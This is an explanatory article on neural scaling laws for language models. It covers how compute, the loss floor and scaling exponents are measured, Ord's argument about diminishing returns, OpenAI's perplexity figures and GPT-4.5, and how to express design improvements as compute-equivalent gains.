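# Adding compute to a fixed design and optimising it: how scaling returns and design improvements interact in machine learning

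## Designs, compute and scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain them by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to the results. Developers use the curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

A developer who wants a better system can give the existing design more computing power, adjust its settings to suit its new size, or change the design itself. Scaling laws allow all three to be compared on one graph. The terms are easiest to explain using language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, because most scaling research studies them.

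### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network computes its output through a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that depend on N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens used in training. A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.

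During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and the batch size is the number of tokens processed between adjustments.

The loss measures how badly the network predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Scaling laws describe the average loss over unseen text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which giving every token equal probability produces a loss of about 10.8 per token. Two models' losses are comparable only if both models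 split text into tokens the same way, so nanochat, a small training codebase by Andrej Karpathy, reports bits per byte of text instead.

### Counting training compute

Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues derived the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N per token.

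DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would need nearly 19 years to do this training.

The formula is a good approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The formula omits the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. At Chinchilla's width of 8,192, this compute would not equal the compute used for the parameters until the length reached about 98,000 tokens.

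The choice of which parameters to count in N also matters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the network's final layer, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that this omission understates compute by roughly 10% for their larger models and roughly 90% for their smaller ones. Because the error varies with model size, it changes the slope of any curve fitted across sizes.

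### The floor under the loss

Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) split the loss, L, into the irreducible loss, E, which is the level a fitted curve approaches as compute increases, and the reducible loss, L − E. They interpret E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, and L − E as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

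This reading holds only if, as Henighan and colleagues assume, an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data exactly. Otherwise, E would also include whatever the design can never learn. The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes successful training as bringing the loss down to the average unpredictability of each token given the tokens before it. More context can never raise this average, so a design that reads longer stretches of text may have a lower floor.

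E is estimated by fitting, and its value for language is uncertain. Henighan and colleagues could not extract a meaningful value from the largest language models of 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for their data, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their dataset, challenged the confidence intervals around their fitted constants.

### Two formulas

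One form of scaling law treats the loss as a function of compute alone:

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−g)

C0 is a reference budget that the analyst picks for convenience. A is the reducible loss at that budget. The scaling exponent g sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

Another form, from Hoffmann and colleagues, keeps model size and data apart:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The letter A has a different value in the two formulas. With the constants published in 2022, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of roughly 1.94, made up of the 1.69 floor, about 0.08 for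 finite size and about 0.16 for finite data.

The first formula follows from the second if the developer always divides the budget optimally. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss over N gives a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion, and both shrink as C^(-g), where g = ab/(a + b). Researchers call a run with this split compute-optimal. Any other split gives a loss above L(C).

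Subtracting E is what makes the law easy to read. Rearranged and put into logarithms, the first formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − g·log(C/C0)

which is a straight line with slope −g. Take an invented design with a floor of 2 and a reducible loss of 1 at the reference budget, which falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. The reducible loss runs 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51. Equal ratios are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so the points lie on a line. The total loss runs 3, 2.8, 2.64, 2.51, and its percentage drops get smaller each time, so on the same axes it bends towards the horizontal.

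On such a graph, a design with a smaller A has a lower line, and a design with a larger g has a steeper one. The graph is accurate only if the value used for E is accurate. If the analyst had guessed a floor of 2.2 for the invented design, the reducible loss would seem to fall faster than it does, and faster still as scale increases. Exponents from fits with a floor are also a different quantity from exponents from fits without one.

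Several theories try to explain why power laws appear at all. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) treats the data as lying on a d-dimensional surface that the model divides into smaller and smaller cells. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters or data points, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) starts from the fact that a few patterns are common and very many are rare, and treats training as gradually learning the rarer ones. Both theories attribute the exponent largely to the data, which would mean that design can do little to change it.

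The experimental record began with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017), which found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition as the training data grew. Better architectures lowered the error curves but did not change their exponents. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the method to model size and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They fitted power laws with no floor, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, fitted the formula with a floor and two penalties, and concluded that developers had been making models too large for their training data. The belief that design shifts the curve without changing its exponent lasted longer, but *How Model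 Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) now disputes it.

### What it means to hold a design fixed

A scaling law describes one design at many sizes, so "one design" has to mean a family of networks rather than a single network. Chen and colleagues define an architecture as "a family of models indexed by compute". If we extend this definition to the rest of training, a fixed design is a rule that takes a compute budget and specifies a complete training run, including the width, depth, number of tokens, batch size and learning rate.

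Their standard transformer, for example, follows a complete rule. The width is always 128 times the depth, so a network of 8 layers is 1,024 wide. Training uses 5 tokens per parameter at every size. The learning rate falls with model size along a fitted curve, and the other settings keep the values that worked best at 8 layers. Karpathy's nanochat derives all of its settings from the depth alone.

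Even the ratio of tokens to parameters is part of the design. A common rule of thumb, drawn from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Chen and colleagues found that the best ratio differs between architectures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 20 is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget; developers go well above it when they want a small model that is cheap to run.

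Without the rule, "the same design, only bigger" can mean several things, and the learning rate is the clearest example. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports an experiment with a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192. With the conventional network setup, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest, where training sometimes broke down altogether.

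A toy network shows the reason. It multiplies its input by one list of n weights and then combines the results using a second list. After a single training step, the output contains a sum of n terms of similar size and the same sign. Doubling the width therefore doubles the sum, even at the same learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* corrects this with the maximal update parametrisation, which scales starting weights and learning rates layer by layer so that the width cancels out. The conventional rule and the new one can describe exactly the same network at width 128 but differ at every other width, and wider networks were reliably better only under the new rule.

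Other settings have the same double meaning:

| Setting | Same absolute value at every size | Adjusted to the size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | one number for all widths | scaled with width, layer by layer |
| Warmup (the initial period of rising learning rate) | 1.57 billion tokens | as many tokens as the model has parameters |
| Batch size | 524,288 tokens | a fitted function of model size |
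| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | one length for all runs | matched to the length of each run |

Kaplan and colleagues mostly used the middle column. Porian and colleagues showed that, with a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens, some of the smaller models reached their best stopping point before the warmup ended, so the law was fitted to results in which the smallest models were at a disadvantage. When they counted the final layer, shortened the warmup and tuned the optimiser for each model size, they got the 2022 rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data instead of the 2020 rule.

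Some settings affect the loss less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few percent. But a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, and a poor rule for choosing settings may raise the loss more at one model size than at another. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three newer optimisers with the standard one. With a suitable rule for adjusting settings to model size, all three kept their advantage from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished under an unsuitable rule. Chen and colleagues likewise found that one architecture's steeper slope disappeared when they trained it with the standard transformer's recipe. An apparent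 difference between two designs' slopes may therefore be due to tuning.

### Adding compute, re-optimising and changing the design

Stating the growth rule makes the developer's options easy to distinguish. A design's ingredients are its architecture, optimiser and data recipe, and its settings, s, are everything in it with a numerical value. L(C, s) is the loss that the ingredients reach with budget C and settings s, and s(C) denotes the settings that the growth rule prescribes for that budget.

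- Adding compute means going from budget C1 to a larger budget C2 and following the rule, from L(C1, s(C1)) to L(C2, s(C2)). This is a move along the design's own curve.
- Re-optimising means keeping the ingredients and the budget C2 but searching for better settings, which brings the loss down to the minimum of L(C2, s) over s. The gain is zero if the rule was already ideal.
- Changing the design means replacing an ingredient, which gives a new function L and a new curve.

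The distinction between re-optimising a design and adding a new ingredient is partly a convention, because the growth rule is part of the design and anyone who re-optimises at many sizes ends up with a new rule. The distinction is still useful because re-optimising only requires a search through known settings, whereas someone has to think of a new ingredient.

Real comparisons often mix re-optimising a design with changing it. Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues kept Gopher's 80 layers but re-optimised other settings by halving the width, more than doubling the peak learning rate, halving the batch size and using over four times as many tokens. They also changed the design by replacing the optimiser Adam with its variant AdamW and altering the tokeniser. In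 separate tests, AdamW did better than Adam. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore overstates, by some amount, what the new settings achieved alone.

Re-optimising a large model directly is rarely practical because each trial requires a full training run, so developers tune small models and apply the settings to larger ones. In *Tensor Programs V*, a 6.7-billion-parameter model using settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The gain from retuning depends on how well the old settings already suit the compute budget. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup and retuned the learning rate and batch size, the loss fell markedly for small budgets but hardly at all for their largest, which the original values already suited.

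## What added compute buys when the design stays fixed

When a developer keeps a design and follows its growth rule, the scaling exponent g determines the return on extra compute. Multiplying the compute budget by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(-g), wherever on the curve the developer starts. Halving the reducible loss therefore requires 2^(1/g) times as much compute. Because 1/g is an exponent, modest differences between estimates of g imply very large differences in the compute needed.

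### The measured exponents

Published compute exponents for language models range from about 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) to 0.154 (Hoffmann and colleagues). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 for transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, a value close to the results of Porian and colleagues.

| Study | Floor E | Exponent g | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | Fall in that loss from ten times the compute |
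|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 1,050,000 times | 11% |
| Porian and colleagues | 1.68 to 2.01 | 0.092 to 0.106 | 690 to 1,900 times | 19% to 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 19% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 90 times | 30% |

Kaplan and colleagues subtracted no floor, so their row describes the total loss.

Even with the most favourable exponent, added compute reduces total loss by a much smaller percentage than reducible loss. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, a compute budget the size of Chinchilla's, divided optimally between parameters and data, gives a reducible loss of 0.24 and a total loss of 1.93. Ten times the compute lowers these to 0.17 and 1.86, and a hundred times lowers them to 0.12 and 1.81. The first tenfold increase therefore cuts reducible loss by 30% but total loss by less than 4%.

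How long a halving takes also depends on how quickly compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, with a fixed design, one halving would take nearly ten years at an exponent of 0.05, a little over five at 0.093 and about three at 0.154.

### Why the studies disagree

The exponents 0.05 and 0.154 differ partly because the first describes the total loss and the second describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is g(L − E)/L, where L is the total loss, E is the floor and g is the exponent for the reducible loss. This slope is always smaller than g and shrinks as the loss nears the floor. With the 2022 constants, it is 0.05 at a loss of 2.5, the same as the 2020 exponent, and only 0.02 at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. A straight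 line through the total losses of smaller models could therefore have a slope of 0.05 while the reducible loss falls three times as steeply. The match is only suggestive, because the two teams used different text and tokenisers.

Text and tokeniser probably account for some of the remaining gap. Gundlach and colleagues used the same tokeniser as Porian and colleagues, on slightly different text, and their exponents match. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokeniser and different text, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. A tokeniser that just cut text into longer pieces would multiply the floor and the reducible loss by the same number, leaving g unchanged. A tokeniser can alter g only in less direct ways, for instance by changing the size of the network's final layer or the patterns that the network has to learn for itself. The text is the more obvious explanation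 if, as Bahri and colleagues argue, the exponent comes largely from the data.

For small models, the fitted exponents are not very sensitive to the value assumed for the floor. On web text, Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit put the floor at 1.69, a replication put it at 1.8, and another group found 1.87 on C4. Gundlach and colleagues, who also used C4, repeated their fits with floors from 1.6 to 2.2, and the exponents changed relatively little. Their models had a reducible loss of about 2.8 at 10^16 FLOP, so moving the floor by 0.3 made only a modest difference. For a model like Chinchilla, which has about 0.25 of reducible loss left, the same shift would be larger than the reducible loss itself.

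The exponent of 0.093 also comes from a narrow range of compute. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Chinchilla used about three million times as much compute. The statistical error on the exponent is below 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the floor and the choice of data. Their agreement with Porian and colleagues is a better reason to trust the figure than the small statistical error.

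### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

All of these exponents imply steeply diminishing returns in loss. The philosopher Toby Ord argues against being impressed by them in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025).

Ord starts with developers' charts, such as the one OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model. It showed scores on a school mathematics competition rising in a straight line as compute increased, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute by a constant factor. When linear progress needs exponentially more compute, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force.

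Charts of loss have logarithmic scales on both axes, and the plotting software crops them so that the line runs from corner to corner. The rate of improvement therefore has to be read from the numbers on the axes rather than the slope on the page. In the 2020 chart, the loss halves from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so the exponent of 0.05 means that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Data must grow as the 11th power and parameters as the 13th. A requirement that grows as a power of the goal normally counts as tractable, but in computer science the powers are rarely higher than 3.

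Ord reads the curve in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper as worse than any power law, because it bends away from a straight line even when both axes are logarithmic. Ord also argues that better algorithms, which by the estimate Ord uses cut the compute needed about threefold a year, lower the constant factor without changing the curve's shape. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each step brought a perceptible leap, but Ord argues that in most fields a 70-fold increase in resources that brought only a perceptible improvement would count as a failure to scale. Ord concludes from the scaling laws that models scale predictably but poorly.

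The arithmetic is correct, but the premise about Hoffmann and colleagues' curve is the weakest, because a floor in the loss makes such a curve bend. With a floor of 1.69, the reciprocal of the loss can never exceed 0.59, and Chinchilla is already at 0.52. The floor makes up most of Chinchilla's loss. If accuracy is instead the reciprocal of the reducible loss (the loss above the floor), the 2022 constants imply that compute grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy, and a 70-fold increase in compute removes 48% of the reducible loss. An exponent of 0.093 gives roughly the 11th power and a 33% reduction.

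The correction weakens Ord's conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because compute requirements that grow as the 6.5th power still rise very steeply. The premise that design doesn't change the shape of the curve is less secure than it was in January 2025, because Chen and colleagues have since reported architectures with different exponents.

More importantly, Ord concedes that real-world effects may scale much better with resources than measures of quality such as loss do. If financial returns rise fast enough as quality improves, a company could rationally pay for a thousandfold increase in compute, especially if the result could replace a large share of human labour. How a fall in loss translates into ability is still disputed.

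### What a small fall in loss can mean

Loss is a logarithm, so halving it is an odd standard of success. When loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rises 20-fold, from 0.25% to 5%. Differences also accumulate over a passage, so a model whose loss is 0.08 lower per token assigns a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3,000 times higher. These figures measure prediction, and only experience with actual models can connect them to what a model can do.

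In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on its own internal code. Log-perplexity is another name for the average cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* call the internal codebase their best test set because they know it is not publicly available, so a model cannot score well by having memorised it.

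| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive use of step-by-step written reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on those problems |

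Between the first row and the last, the loss falls by 23% and the typical probability rises by ten percentage points. Over the same interval, OpenAI's models went from holding a conversation to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say what they will be.

This is good evidence that a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in ability, but it does not show the return on compute for a fixed design. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka remarks that a version with training compute on the horizontal axis would be welcome. The designs also changed. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026 than before, and OpenAI credits long-term research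 as well as compute for that steep fall.

The pairs also don't show that the lower loss caused each new ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, asks how much of the correlation arises just because everything about the models improves over time. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to forecast the loss a model will reach with ten times the budget, but has no way to look up what that model will be able to do.

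Among the limits OpenAI lists is that the floor for its code is unknown. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 47% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.5, but only 29% if it were 0.2. Pachocki expects progress in loss to appear slower as models approach the floor, while each smaller gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. That expectation supports the reply to Ord, but it is hard to test without knowing the floor.

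The measure also leaves out advances made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning step by step before answering greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.

Results from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test sets and training data. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had permission to use OpenAI's test set and already used the same tokeniser as OpenAI, according to Microsoft's statement in thezvi. OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable with each other either, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published figures may not correct for the change. Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's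 shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a large scale-up of pretraining. Many people found it disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the publication that OpenAI seemed to think GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 six months later despite very likely using less training compute.

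GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, less than 4% below GPT-4's 0.91. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had usually raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole version number, so a half step would be about tenfold. If GPT-4.5 did use ten times the compute of GPT-4, the 2020 exponent would put its loss at 0.81. A floor on the loss would produce a shortfall of this kind, and so might a different exponent for code than for web text. The estimate is rough, but it supports Ord, since loss fell even less than the exponent in the original argument would suggest.

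The return looks different when measured by ability. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with a capability index based on many benchmarks. The scores appear in IT之家's news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and scores 127, while GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 137. Ten points is a real gain, as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose pretraining losses are almost identical.

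But OpenAI's reasoning models gained more with almost no change in loss. The o1 model has the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 142.5, and o3 reaches 149 with a loss of 0.902. Their advantage came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not reflect this training. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024, so users were already comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had it. Much of their disappointment was about what else OpenAI could have done with the compute.

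The mismatch is wider for later models. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ranking by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 above o3 and level with GPT-5.5. The pairs in OpenAI's post have the same problem, because each loss is for a base model, while some of the abilities are those of that model after further training. Some of what Pachocki associates with 0.76 may therefore be due to better post-training.

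Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. To estimate the return to pretraining compute from ability, we would need to compare base models that then received the same later training. The closest pair in these figures, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, differ in design as well as scale. Even identical later training might not be enough for a clear estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that loss and capability indices can show different trends because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

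The pause in pretraining scale-ups after GPT-4.5 is similarly weak evidence that the returns had run out. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step on the old trend, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Post-training offered comparable gains for far less compute, so OpenAI could postpone the larger run. According to Transformer, xAI kept scaling up and pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that xAI's algorithms had fallen behind.

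## Measuring a design improvement in units of compute

A difference in loss between two designs is hard to interpret by itself, because a fall of 0.02 may take a little extra compute to obtain or a great deal. Researchers therefore often ask how many times more compute the old design would need to match the new one's loss. That number is the new design's compute-equivalent gain.

### From a single ratio to a function

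The measure comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but the techniques improved scores on different benchmarks with different units. They start with the scores of two models that used the same compute C, one with the technique and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the technique would reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. All the models have to be compute-optimal, because any compute wasted in training the models without the technique would inflate C′.

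Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds from published scores. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. The size of a gain depends heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Studies of pretraining mostly measure loss, which gives one number per design, but that number still depends on the text used.

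In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the same quantity a compute multiplier. In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer get a $10 million result for $5 million and a $100 million result for $50 million. This assumes that the multiplier is the same at both budgets. Davidson and colleagues left open whether it stays the same with scale, though they noted that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more.

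Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single ratio with a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new design with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old design with compute C. A published multiplier is the value of f at one compute budget.

### The gain between two power laws

Suppose that both designs follow power laws with the same floor, E:

old design: L = E + a·C^(−gA)

new design: L = E + b·C^(−gB)

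Giving the new design C/f and setting the losses equal removes the floor:

a·C^(−gA) = b·(C/f)^(−gB)

Collecting the powers of C gives f^gB = (a/b)·C^(gB − gA), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/gB) · C^(1 − gA/gB)

The gain f is constant only if the exponent of C is zero, which requires gA = gB. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f varies with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if researchers somehow knew an improvement was scale-invariant, they could test it at just one scale, but otherwise they need to test it at many.

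As an invented example, suppose gA is 0.08, gB is 0.10, and the two designs have the same loss at 10^18 FLOP. The exponent of C is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so f grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute.

| Old design's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, relative to 10^18 FLOP | New design's compute for the same loss | Gain f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.45 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 0.4 |
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 10^18 | 1 |
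| 10^20 | 0.69 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 2.5 |
| 10^23 | 0.40 | 10^22 | 10 |
| 10^28 | 0.16 | 10^26 | 100 |

When f varies, a quoted gain also depends on whether the analyst starts from the compute used on the old design or on the new one. In the example, a developer who uses 10^23 FLOP on the old design could have reached the same loss with a tenth as much on the new one, so the gain is tenfold by Gundlach and colleagues' definition. Davidson and colleagues' definition gives about 18 instead, because the old design would need about 18 times as much compute to match the loss that the new one reaches with 10^23 FLOP.

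Real exponents can differ by more than this. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led language modelling before transformers, and 0.093 for transformers. With these exponents, the formula gives a gain that grows tenfold for roughly every 4,000-fold increase in compute.

Extrapolating f is risky because small errors in the exponents grow into large errors in the gain over many orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% and recalculated the total gain at a 2023 budget from all the innovations they studied. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they held the coefficient constant instead, which fixes the curve at a budget of one FLOP, the range was 17× to 2.16 million×. An analyst should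 therefore state the gain at a budget inside the measured range and treat its growth beyond that range as a separate, weaker estimate.

### Better constants, better exponents and lower floors

If both designs have the same scaling exponent g, the formula reduces to f = (a/b)^(1/g). A design that lowers the reducible loss by 10% is therefore equivalent to about doubling the compute if g is 0.154, and about tripling it if g is 0.093. The power 1/g also magnifies errors. When g is 0.093, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes f by about 11%.

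Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, worked out where a constant gain can come from when designs share a floor and the exponents of the two-penalty formula. The new design may need fewer operations per token, lose less from having a finite number of parameters, or lose less from seeing a finite amount of data. The total gain is the product of these three factors. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, halving the coefficient on the size penalty would have the same effect as using 7.7 times the compute, and halving the coefficient on the data penalty the same effect as using about 12 times.

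Chu and colleagues also prove that the gain stays constant while the difference in loss shrinks to zero. At an exponent of 0.1, a gain of 2 lowers the reducible loss by about 7%. The reduction is 0.07 when the old design's reducible loss is 1, but 0.017 when it is 0.25. On a chart of total loss, the new design would seem to be losing its advantage, even though it would still need half as much compute as the old design to reach the same loss.

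A better exponent makes f grow as a power of C, so a plot of f against C on logarithmic axes is a rising straight line. Chen and colleagues take a flat line to mean a better constant and a rising line to mean a better exponent.

A lower floor also makes f rise, however. If both designs have exponent g and the new floor is lower by Δ, the same algebra gives

f(C) = ((a + Δ·C^g)/b)^(1/g)

With a = b = 1 at the reference budget, g = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the gain is 1.6 at the reference budget, 4.3 at 100,000 times that budget and 58 at ten billion times. The line bends upwards, but over a few orders of magnitude it could easily look straight. Researchers usually can't tell the two cases apart because they assume a common floor. Chen and colleagues fitted the floor on the standard transformer and applied it to every variant, so a variant with a lower floor would appear to have a better exponent.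 Gundlach and colleagues' assumption has more support because separate fits for their LSTMs and transformers all gave floors close to 1.9.

Chu and colleagues did fit a separate floor for each design when they compared NESTOR, a transformer that uses only some of its attention parameters for each token, with a more conventional sparse transformer. The exponents agreed to three digits and NESTOR's floor was lower, which implies that its gain grows with scale. But the gains they measured at four sizes ranged from 1.13 to 1.29 and showed no trend. Four sizes are too few to tell whether the lower floor is real.

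### Curves that cross

In the invented example, f is 0.4 at 10^16 FLOP, so the new design, which is better at larger scales, needs 2.5 times as much compute to match the old one at that scale. Any two power laws with the same floor and different exponents cross at some amount of compute, though it may be far outside the range anyone will use. A researcher who tested the new design only below the crossing would reject it.

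Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some evidence of this in small language models of two sizes. They divided innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent, the latter being those whose main benefits come at high compute. Models with the compute-dependent innovations did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and about as well at the larger. This is consistent with a crossing, but the innovations did not overtake the baseline, and two sizes are too few to establish a curve.

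Data filtering, usually an improvement, can become a disadvantage as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared about 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it, training models of many sizes on each dataset and repeating the data as often as was useful. As compute grew, the raw text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on four of the filtered sets. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on raw text than on all five after enough training. Filtering therefore has a gain over raw text that is above 1 at small budgets and below 1 at large ones.

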